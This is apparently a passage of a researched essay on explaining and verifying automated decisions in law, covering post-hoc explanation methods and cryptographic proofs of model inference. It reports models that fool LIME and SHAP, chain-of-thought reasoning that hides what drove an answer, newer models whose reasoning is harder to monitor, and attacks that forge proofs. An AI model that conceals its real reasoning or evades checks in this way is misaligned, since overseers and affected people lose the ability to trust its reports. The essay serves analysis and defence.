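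The last purpose is to detect unlawful grounds. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice said that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions guard against, among other dangers, discrimination by ethnic origin, religion, health and other traits. The Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to use such sensitive data, or data from social networks, to assess creditworthiness. The Senate committee also saw explanation as a deterrent, since lenders who know they must explain their decisions have more reason not to discriminate.

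Individual explanations are weakest at this last task. If a lender names a forbidden factor, the case is simple, but few lenders would. An applicant whose explanation mentions their address might suspect that it stands in for ethnicity, as Gijs van Dijck suspected of OxRec's neighbourhood score. Confirming this requires comparing many people's results, which an applicant can't do with only their own explanation.

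### Would a proof count as compliance?

None of these texts mentions cryptographic proofs, so the answer has to be partly inferred. Regulation B comes closest to settling it. A proof of inference would show that the lender's committed model gave the applicant a failing score. But Regulation B expressly excludes a failing score as a reason, so a lender that proves the score has still not met the requirement to give a reason.

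The GDPR ruling also suggests that a cryptographic proof is not enough. If a formula is too hard for CK to understand, a proof about a hidden formula is no better, because it gives her even less information about why she failed. A proof alone would probably also fall short of the "clear and comprehensible" explanation required by the Consumer Credit Directive and the "main elements of the decision" required by Article 86. No court has ruled on this, but one is unlikely to accept a proof on its own under any of the three European laws.

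A company also could not keep a trade secret, such as its formula, from an authority or court by offering a proof of its claims instead. The Court of Justice held that the company must hand over the allegedly protected information so that the authority or court can decide how much to pass on. A company that offered only a proof would be making that decision itself. It might still use a proof to persuade the judge that CK needs to see less.

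Proofs could be more useful for the question the Court of Justice left open, how CK can know that an explanation is true. Suppose that Dun & Bradstreet had published a single commitment to its scoring model and had to attach a proof to every score. A fixed formula gives only one result for the same data, so the company could not have proved both the good score it sent CK and the bad one it gave the operator. The expert's solution was to disclose a year's worth of scores, but this threatened other people's privacy, and the Vienna court wondered whether only a judge should see the scores. A zero-knowledge proof could show CK, without revealing anyone's data, that the company had used the same rule for everybody. It would not show that the rule gave her data equal weight, unless the specification included that claim.

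Cryptographic proofs would fit the proposed American evidence rule best, because its tests concern reliability and do not mention explanation. A proof of inference would help show that a party applied a method correctly to the input in the case, and a property certificate could support the claim that the method is reliable. The judge would still have to decide whether the input was good enough, and whether the people or photographs in the certified test were similar enough to those in the case.

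## How far can today's explanations be trusted?

An explanation can fail to match the decision, as Dun & Bradstreet's did, even when nobody means to mislead. The usual methods for explaining complex models produce approximations, which differ from method to method. Anyone comparing proofs with explanations should therefore look at the explanations people actually get.

### How three common methods work

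LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all change the facts of a case and observe how the result changes.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. Suppose again that the county has replaced its points with a deep network. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the defendant's record and asks the network to score each one. It then looks for an additive formula, much like the county's old one, that comes as close as possible to the network's scores. If f is the network, g the simple formula and w(x) a weight that is larger for copies resembling the real record, LIME minimises

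the sum over all copies x of w(x) × (f(x) − g(x))², plus a penalty for each fact that g uses.

The points in g are the explanation, and they hold only for defendants similar to this one. If the network treats a missed date differently for a 19-year-old and a 50-year-old, LIME will give the two different formulas, and neither formula will describe the network as a whole.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a defendant's score among the facts about them. It needs a baseline, a set of people to compare the defendant with. It starts from their average score, reveals the defendant's facts one at a time and records how much each one moves the expected score. Because the order can matter, it averages each fact's effect over all possible orders.

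The order makes no difference in the county's points formula. Each fact's share is the defendant's points for that fact minus the average points for it. Suppose the baseline is everyone the county scored last year, and that they had one prior arrest on average, 40% were under 25, and 25% had missed a court date.

| Fact | Defendant's points | Average points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 6 | 3 | +3 |
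| Under 25 | 2 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| A missed court date | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Total | 12 | 4.8 | +7.2 |

The shares always add up to the gap between the defendant's score and the average, but they depend on the baseline. If the county compared the defendant only with other people under 25, and that group had the same average arrests and missed dates, the share for age would fall from 1.2 to zero.

The shares also depend on whether SHAP explains the number or the label "high risk". Suppose it explains the label and compares the defendant with a single older person who has a clean record. The three facts can be revealed in six orders. The missed date brings the total to 10 or more in three of them, the arrests do in the other three, and age never does. So the arrests and the missed date get half the credit each, and age gets none, although it added 2 points to the score.

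A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would have changed the decision. For this defendant, either one fewer arrest or no missed court dates would have been enough. Ideally the method reports the smallest such change, but somebody has to decide whether an arrest is a bigger change than a missed court date. The Court of Justice suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation for CK.

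### Who chooses the explanation?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues used four methods to explain the same model's prediction about one person in a standard income dataset. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the 12 facts about that person, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth fact highest. On German credit data with 20 facts per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

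The methods can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. Age accounts for 2 points of the invented score, 1.2 points of the gap from the average and none of the label. All three statements are true, but they answer different questions. Bordt and colleagues argue that the mathematics doesn't determine which question is the right one, so whoever provides the explanation gets to choose.

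The choice of explanation method, settings and baseline matters little when both sides want the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. But a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to choose the explanation that suits it, because the applicant may use the explanation against it. The bank can make each of these choices itself and defend it as reasonable. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot do what the law requires of them when the two sides have opposed interests.

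A regulator could respond by prescribing one method and one baseline. Regulation B partly does this, and its comparison with applicants who only just qualified is much like SHAP with a fixed baseline. But the bank would still choose the model, even if it had to prove that it had run SHAP correctly. In one of Bordt and colleagues' tests, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations even for a person about whom the models agreed.

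A dishonest company can design a model so that these explanations are misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers that judged real people by race or sex alone, yet LIME and SHAP usually ranked a harmless factor as the most important. Both methods test a model on artificial records, which often look different from those of real people, so the classifiers could detect them and treat them differently. The attack is seven years old and targeted the standard versions of the two methods, but nobody has since shown that an applicant could rule out a similar attack from the explanation alone.

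Bordt and colleagues' experiments, which used small public datasets, show how much room a company has to shape its explanations, but not how many companies take advantage of it. The researchers also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for an auditor, but a rejected applicant usually gets one answer about one case and can't query the model.

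### Explanations that fit almost any model

Even an honestly chosen explanation may reveal very little about a model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* what an explanation adds to what a person already learns about a model from its decision. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model might treat other people.

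A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. Günther and colleagues proved that an exact SHAP explanation of an applicant's score is uninformative if the applicant knows that the bank uses a tree but not how many questions it contains. For any finite list of other people, every combination of scores that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. This is because a tree with enough questions can isolate each person on the list in a tiny box, which leaves the rest of the tree free to produce the required SHAP values.

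If the bank reveals that its tree reaches every decision in at most ten yes-or-no questions, the same SHAP values now exclude some possibilities, because such a tree has at most 1,024 endpoints and cannot treat everybody as a separate case. Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for other methods. Counterfactuals, for example, provide no information about an arbitrarily complicated model unless they come with a guarantee that no smaller change would have reversed the decision, which commonly used search programs do not provide.

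These theorems apply to tables of facts, not images or text, and they depend on what the recipient already knows. Every real model has some limit on its complexity, so a bank could make its explanations more useful by disclosing that limit. The theorems' standard for an informative explanation is also low, since an explanation can meet it and still be of no practical help to the applicant.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

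The defendant with 12 points would use an explanation to get a mistaken label corrected. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) found that the common explanation methods offer only weak grounds for such a challenge.

A surprising explanation is weak evidence that a model is faulty. In one example, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, though most people would expect the opposite. Even if they are right, the model is wrong about somebody whose facts resemble the applicant's. It may still be right about the applicant, and almost every model makes mistakes somewhere. A surprising counterfactual has the same weakness. A lender that refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an otherwise identical 18-year-old may have a good legal reason.

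Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision. The plainest case is a factual error that changed the result, such as an arrest that belongs to someone else. To find such an error and test its effect, the defendant needs to see the recorded facts and run a few corrected versions through the model. The defendant, rather than the county, chooses the change in this counterfactual, so the county can much less easily steer attention towards harmless facts. Evidence that the model did not use can also overturn a decision. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce dated drafts.

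Their last kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose that the county trains 100 networks on the same files by the same procedure, changing only the random starting weights, and that all are about equally accurate. Seventy of them label the defendant high risk and 30 do not. Whichever label the record really warrants, at least 30 of the networks are wrong. If the county has no reason to prefer one network over another, a network chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging this defendant. No explanation of a single network would reveal that. (The calculation assumes that the recorded facts are correct.)

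When a person makes the final decision, an explanation of the model covers only part of that decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the affected person also needs to know how the decision-maker used the model's recommendation. Loomis would have needed to know both how COMPAS reached its scores and how much they influenced the judge.

### Language models that give their own reasons

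Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. If a bank gave such a model an applicant's file, the model could return a refusal and a page of fluent reasons. Those reasons are useful only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually led to the refusal.

A common test of a model's written reasoning is to ask a question with an added hint that suggests a particular answer. Researchers select the cases in which the model changes its answer to match the hint, then check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the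 answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

A correct answer can also come with an unfaithful explanation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a calculation with something like a remembered table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. That explanation resembles what people write about addition, and nothing in it would make a reader suspicious.

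The evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length are more faithful than those that are not, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation, but also evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model probably does not need many written steps to refuse a loan based on a short file, so its stated reasons may be least reliable for this kind of decision.

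The models in the hint and addition experiments are now old, but there are signs that newer ones reveal less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

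### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious approach, in which researchers try to find the parts of a network that matter and work out how they interact to produce its behaviour. A LIME explanation only has to match a network's outputs near one case, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the steps of a mechanistic explanation to match the network's internal steps as well. They also acknowledge that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn.

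Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed for a full account of how networks work. This has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

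Others are more hopeful. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, it removes one obstacle, but a defendant would still need to know how thousands of understandable units combined to produce one label. For now, no court could expect to get a complete account of a large network's decision.

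### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that institutions should avoid unreliable explanations by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because the calculation such a model performs is itself the explanation.

Rudin argues that simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests, and have been carefully prepared. This is her reply to the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. One of her examples is a learned model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On ProPublica's Florida data, it was as accurate as COMPAS.

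Rudin also argues more generally that many problems have a great many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a collection that large probably includes a simple one. This abundance is also why a bank can choose a model with convenient explanations, and why the defendant had 30 dissenting networks. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

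Rudin's evidence from criminal justice is solid but limited. Every method in Dressel and Farid's comparison was wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that the available records do not predict rearrest very well. A bank with thousands of transactions per customer cannot conclude from this tie that a simple model will match a complex one. Rudin's general argument implies only that a good simple model is likely to exist, so somebody has to look for it in each case, and she accepts that this can take considerable effort and expertise.

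Defenders of post-hoc methods point out that these work with any model, so using them doesn't require giving up accuracy. This is an advantage if the best simple model is clearly less accurate, but it doesn't make the explanations more reliable. Bordt and colleagues see interpretable models as the fallback if the law requires strong explanations. They warn that relying on them may hold back innovation, and they knew of no research testing whether such models resist manipulation by a company that wants to hide something.

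A model that looks simple can also mislead. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP may be uninformative even for a model that only adds up one contribution per fact, if each contribution can follow an arbitrarily complicated curve. People also still need to check readable models, as the years of miscalculated OxRec scores showed.

These objections do not seem strong enough to refute Rudin's milder proposal. For a bail or credit score that uses a few dozen recorded facts, building an interpretable model and comparing it with the complex one takes little work. If the complex model performs much better, the court or lender at least knows what it would give up by rejecting that model.

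The comparison is much harder when the input is an image, a recording or free text. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, and no single one is meaningful on its own in the way an arrest is. No short list of rules over pixels will recognise a face. Rudin describes a partial solution, an image network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training pictures. A person can look at the matching parts and disagree. But the network still learns from examples what counts as a match, and nobody can follow that calculation by hand.

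Speech raises the same problem, since a recording is a long series of air-pressure measurements. For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training language models from the start so that people can trace an output to parts of the input, to recognisable concepts and to training data. It argues that methods applied after training cannot guarantee this, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions and does not require the model to base them on anything a person can read. Such a model might give a rejected applicant better reasons than a chain of thought does. But it would still contain far too many weights for anyone to check the whole calculation, which a defence lawyer can do with the county's three lines.

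## How is a model's output proved, and what does it cost?

Nobody can follow a large network's calculation by hand, but a computer can repeat it. A defence lawyer who doubted that the county's network had returned "high risk" could ask for the weights and run the network again on the defendant's record. For a large model, this requires an expensive machine, and the owner has to reveal the weights. A proof of inference avoids both problems, but the owner's computer has to do a great deal of extra work to produce it.

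Most current systems follow the same basic steps. The model's owner commits to the weights and rewrites the network as whole-number arithmetic. One technique proves the long sums that make up most of the calculation, another proves the remaining steps, and a hash function replaces the back-and-forth between prover and checker.

### Fixing the weights and the arithmetic

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two sets of data that produce the same string. Many systems use hashes to commit to a network's weights through a Merkle tree. The owner cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until a single string remains, the commitment. To show that one of a million pieces is part of the commitment, the owner reveals only that piece and 20 hashes. If the owner had instead hashed all the weights at once, proving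 anything about one weight would require revealing all of them.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that first uses an error-correcting code to encode the weights as a list of numbers twice as long. Changing one weight then changes about half of the encoded numbers, so a dishonest owner cannot limit a change to a few numbers that random spot checks might miss.

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Solberg points out that results also vary with the software and with how many requests the computer handles together. The network's owner therefore makes a close copy that uses only integers and has a fixed rule for every rounding.

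The copy calculates in a finite field, which here means it keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. Modulo 101, for example, 100 + 3 is 2, and −1 is the same as 100. Division works too, because every number except zero has an inverse (3 × 34 is 102, or 1, so dividing by 3 means multiplying by 34). Sable uses the prime 2,130,706,433. This arithmetic is exact and, as in school algebra, two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two values. Trying a random value is therefore a good way to expose a false formula.

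### Sumcheck on the invented score

The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in the early 1990s, uses this fact to check long sums. The county's score is a short sum, but it illustrates every step of the protocol. For the defendant with 12 points, multiplying each weight by its input gives 3×2 + 2×1 + 4×1. Adding an unused fourth place makes a two-by-two grid, with rows numbered by a and columns by b.

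| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | arrests: 3 × 2 | under 25: 2 × 1 |
| a = 1 | missed date: 4 × 1 | unused: 0 × 0 |

The county claims that the four products add up to 12. It has committed to the weights, and the defendant's lawyer knows the inputs. Both sides extend the grid with formulas that match it at its four places and also have values everywhere else:

weight(a, b) = 3 + a − b − 3ab

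input(a, b) = 2 − a − b

The weights are secret, so only the county can write down their formula. It multiplies the two formulas, adds up the two columns and sends the lawyer the result, 8 − 5a + a². This formula should give the total of each row. The lawyer puts in a = 0 to get 8 and a = 1 to get 4, and confirms that they add up to the claimed 12.

The lawyer now picks a random a from 0 to 100, say 5. The county's formula gives 8 − 25 + 25 = 8, so the county has to show that the entries in the imaginary row number 5 add up to 8. It sends a formula for those entries, −24 + 40b + 16b². At b = 0 and b = 1 this gives −24 and 32, which add up to 8. The lawyer picks a second random value, b = 3, and the formula gives −24 + 120 + 144 = 240, or 38 modulo 101.

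The lawyer has one multiplication left to check. She calculates the extended input at a = 5 and b = 3, which is 2 − 5 − 3 = −6. The county uses its commitment to prove that the extended weight at the same point is −40. The product is 240, as it should be, so the lawyer accepts the score of 12.

Suppose instead that a clerk wants to get a friend with the same record released, and has the county's computer claim a total of 9, just below the threshold. The computer can't send the true formula, 8 − 5a + a², because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. It has to send a false one, such as 8 − 8a + a², whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 1. When the lawyer picks a = 5, the false formula gives −7, while the true one gives 8. The computer now has to support a second false claim, that the next formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to −7. It can send −24 + 25b + 16b², which meets that condition. But at b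 = 3 this formula gives 195, while the last multiplication gives 240. Modulo 101 these are 94 and 38, which don't match, so the lawyer rejects the proof.

The clerk could have succeeded only if the lawyer had happened to pick a value at which a false formula agrees with the true one. Each round has at most two such values out of 101, so the chance over both rounds is at most 4/101, or about 4%. In general, a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, and in a field with q elements a cheat succeeds with probability at most 2n/q. Sable draws its random values for this step from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. For a sum of a billion terms, which takes 30 rounds, the chance is at most about 3 in 10³⁶.

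In this small example, the lawyer did more work than multiplying the four pairs would have taken. The method saves work when the sums are long. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the checker can pick a random place in the extended grid of results, where the value depends on a single sum of 4,096 terms. Twelve rounds of sumcheck are enough for that sum. Each sumcheck ends with a claim about the inputs of one layer, which are the outputs of the layer before. Another sumcheck proves that claim, and so on back to the original record. This chain of sumchecks is the GKR protocol, named after its three inventors.

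A plain sumcheck is not zero-knowledge. The county's first message gave 4 at a = 1, and since the second row contains only the missed date, the lawyer has learned how many points the model assigns to a missed date. Systems that hide the weights mix random numbers into the messages to prevent this. Sable does not, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. He recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

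### Steps that are not sums

Some steps in a network are hard to write as sums and products, such as turning negative numbers into zero or applying the county's threshold, which turns a total into a label. For these steps, the two sides agree on a table of all permitted input-output pairs, such as 9 with "low" and 12 with "high". The prover then shows that every pair from these steps appears in the table.

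A common method, LogUp, does this by adding fractions. Suppose that the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and that the calculation looked up 2 twice and 3 once. The checker picks a random r, and the prover shows that

1/(r − 2) + 1/(r − 2) + 1/(r − 3) = 2/(r − 2) + 1/(r − 3).

The left side has one fraction for every lookup, and the right side has one for every table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover says it was used. If the calculation had used a 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(r − 7), and the two sides would be equal only for a few unlucky choices of r. The prover uses sumchecks to prove both sums.

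A cheat can defeat this method by using a forbidden value as many times as the prime. Modulo 101, any number added to itself 101 times gives zero, so using the forbidden 7 exactly 101 times would remove it from the equation. This is possible in practice because a language model with 32 billion weights needs about 700 billion lookups in Sable to process 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than Sable's prime. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into batches that are each smaller than the prime, and proves that this restores the guarantee.

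### Replacing the lawyer's random choices

In the example, the lawyer had to answer the county's messages in real time. A judge who read the exchange later would also learn little from it, since the lawyer and the county could have agreed on the random values beforehand. If the clerk had known that the lawyer would pick a = 5, the computer could have reported a false score of 9 and sent 40 + 29a + a². The values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 70, which add up to 110, or 9 modulo 101. At a = 5 the formula gives 210, or 8 modulo 101, the same as the true formula. The computer could then have sent correct messages for the rest of the exchange, and the lawyer would have accepted the false score.

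In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to remove the live exchange. The prover calculates each challenge by hashing the commitment, the input, the claim and all the messages so far, instead of receiving a random one from the verifier. The clerk's computer cannot fit the formula to the challenge, because any change to the formula produces a new challenge. The finished proof is a file that an appeal court can check years later.

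The clerk can still keep trying until a lucky challenge comes up. With 101 possible values, a few dozen attempts might be enough, which is why the field must be very large. Solberg calculates that a cheat in Sable has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of getting past any one step, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would almost certainly fail.

### What proofs of inference cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the computing resources these systems need and explains why they need so much. AI chips are built to multiply small numbers quickly and imprecisely, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and there are far more of these than weights. Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers for the 16,384 tokens mentioned above.

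Even so, proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a text of 2,048 tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole replies instead of single passes, but from much smaller models, at up to 174 tokens a minute. Spreading the work over several machines raised this to 1,855 tokens a minute.

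In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way to check that a reply came from the model a provider claims to run. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres, which is more than 5,000 times as fast if the two machines were comparable.

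| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | one A100 GPU |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | 174 tokens a minute | server without GPU |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | server without GPU |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 110 tokens a second | one H100 GPU |
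| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the systems differ in what they prove and how securely. Llama 4 Maverick also takes less computation to run than its size suggests. It is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Maverick uses about 17 billion, and the amount of computation FlashProve needs depends mainly on that number.

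*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives more figures. Committing to the model takes the owner about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests. FlashProve reaches its top speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. It proves a single request at 17 tokens a second, so a full-length one takes about a minute. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 to 21 seconds. Producing the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

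That overhead looks affordable for high-stakes decisions, though it would be prohibitively expensive for a chatbot company that had to prove every reply. If the Dutch probation service had used a model like Llama 4 Maverick for its roughly 43,500 risk scores a year, and each case had fitted into one FlashProve request, a single H100 could have proved a year's scores in under five days. Sable, with a 32-billion-parameter model, costs 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request at public GPU prices. The computing cost of a proof would be negligible for a short formula like OxRec's.

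### What a FlashProve proof establishes

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is less than two pages of text. Solberg, whose system competes with it, adds that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random sampling that usually varies a chatbot's wording. A provider could also cut a reply short and still have a valid proof for the part that remains.

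These limits would matter less to a court than to a chatbot user, because if the county asked a language model for one word, "high" or "low", it might need a proof of only one token. But a file with police reports and a long criminal record would be too long to use as the input.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises a more basic objection. FlashProve, like other full proof systems, proves the output of an integer copy of the model, but customers normally get their replies from the floating-point original, and the two sometimes disagree. Solberg reports that FlashProve's copy of Llama 4 Maverick ranks a different next token first than the original does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's copy of Qwen2.5, the figure is 13.7%. An honest provider would therefore be unable to prove some of its genuine replies. Song also shows that the pattern of missing proofs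 can leak information about the hidden calculation.

A court or bank can avoid this by basing its decisions on the integer copy. Its decisions would be somewhat slower and perhaps less accurate, though Solberg found that Sable's copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Anyone testing the model's accuracy would then have to test the copy.

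Language models add another difficulty because part of the rule they follow can be in the prompt. Suppose a bank secretly put "be strict with applicants from the harbour district" before each application. A proof that the committed model produced "refuse" from this text would still be valid. To establish procedural regularity, the bank would have to commit to its instructions as well as the weights, and the specification would have to include both. Song's design does this.

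With all of that in place, the proof shows which model produced the output and from which input, but not that the output is correct. The proof is still valid if the model misreads a criminal record or reports an arrest that never happened.

### Cheaper checks and what they ask one to trust

Checking a FlashProve proof does not require trusting the model's owner, the chipmaker or another expert. Other methods take much less computation, but each requires trusting someone or something.

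Trusted hardware is the most developed of these. A special processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement about it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The processor also prevents the machine's operator from accessing the data it is processing, which proofs of inference do not attempt. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using this approach so that customers' data can be read only inside servers verified as trustworthy. The model runs at nearly its normal speed. But a defendant would have to rely on the manufacturer, a company that has no part in the case. As Song points out, anyone relying on the signature trusts the manufacturer's keys and internal software, and trusts that nobody can extract secrets from the chip by measuring it while it works.

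Only someone who has the weights can repeat the calculation. A court could appoint an expert under a duty of confidentiality, as the Vienna court did for CK, and a party that disputes the result could bring in a second. If the two experts' results differ, their computers can find the first operation on which they disagree by comparing intermediate results halfway through, then halfway through the part where they diverge, and so on. For a calculation with a billion operations, this takes about 30 steps, and the judge then has to check only that operation. The procedure gives the right answer as long as at least one of the experts is honest and both computers round in exactly the same way.

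A variant that needs less computation compares fingerprints of the values inside the model. *TOPLOC* stores a compact summary of these values while the model runs, and a checker with the same model later recalculates them for comparison. In its tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, the guarantee is statistical, and the checker needs the model's weights.

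*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to avoid repeating the full calculation. The owner commits to the weights and to every value the network computed in producing its answer. The checker picks one unit in the last layer and recalculates its value from the units that feed into it, then picks one of those units at random and does the same, until the path reaches the original input. Checking isolated units worked badly in the paper's experiments, because a substituted model often differed from the real one only in the later layers. Following a whole path solved this problem and cut the owner's extra work from minutes to milliseconds.

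The method relies on the assumption that two models with clearly different answers also differ in many places internally. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, and every method they tried for forging the inner values failed. This is decent evidence, but a cleverer forger might succeed. The checks also reveal some of the model's inner values, so they are not zero-knowledge.

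Song's system combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so the owner can keep the model secret and run it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In exchange, the guarantee is looser, and at the default settings it does not cover an owner who skips just under half of the work. Lowering this threshold from a half to a tenth means a proof takes about 6.6 times as many computing resources.

Sampling suits a regulator better than a defendant. If a lender cheats on thousands of loans, even a weak check will eventually catch it, and a heavy fine makes cheating unattractive. A defendant with a single bail hearing gets only one check, and catching the county in a later case does little to help that person.

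### How a valid-looking proof can be wrong

The guarantees of a full proof depend on the whole system being sound, and researchers have found weaknesses at several levels.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used an attack on the Fiat-Shamir method to break a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, whatever hash function it used. Security arguments for Fiat-Shamir usually treat the hash function as if it produced perfectly random values. Cryptographers had known for decades that this assumption could fail, but their only examples were protocols designed to fail.

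Their attack works because a hash function is itself a program. They built a calculation that, besides its ordinary work, computes the same hash that will determine the challenge. The data inside it can then depend on a value that the prover is supposed to learn only after fixing everything. The prover is then like the clerk who knew that the lawyer would pick 5. For any program and any false result, they could write a second program that gives the same outputs as the first on every input, yet comes with a valid proof of the false result. Somebody therefore has to check how a program was written as well as what it computes.

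A hidden hash function is easy to rule out in the county's points formula, which is only three lines of arithmetic. It is harder to rule out in a large network, because the owner chooses billions of weights that nobody else sees. The published attack uses a specially written program. Turning a language model into such a program would be much harder, but it is difficult to show that nobody could do it. One defence is to choose a hash function that is too complicated for the program being proved to compute. Sable's security analysis still makes the usual assumption that the hash behaves like a random function.

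Mistakes in translating a calculation into field arithmetic are a more ordinary danger. Suppose the county wants to prove that a defendant has at least 10 points without revealing the total. Its programmer writes the condition "total = 10 + d", intending d to be zero or more. But arithmetic modulo 101 has no negative numbers, so a defendant with 9 points satisfies the condition with d = 100, because 10 + 100 = 110, which equals 9 modulo 101. The county could produce a valid proof that this defendant is high risk. The programmer should have added a second condition, for example that d appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 50.

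Large numbers also cause trouble. Someone with 35 arrests should get 105 points for them, but 105 modulo 101 is 4, which is not high risk. Real networks run into the same limit, because their sums can come close to a prime of about 2 billion. Solberg deals with this by proving that every step in Sable has an upper bound and allows exactly one result. A developer who forgot one of these bounds might never notice, since honest proofs would still work.

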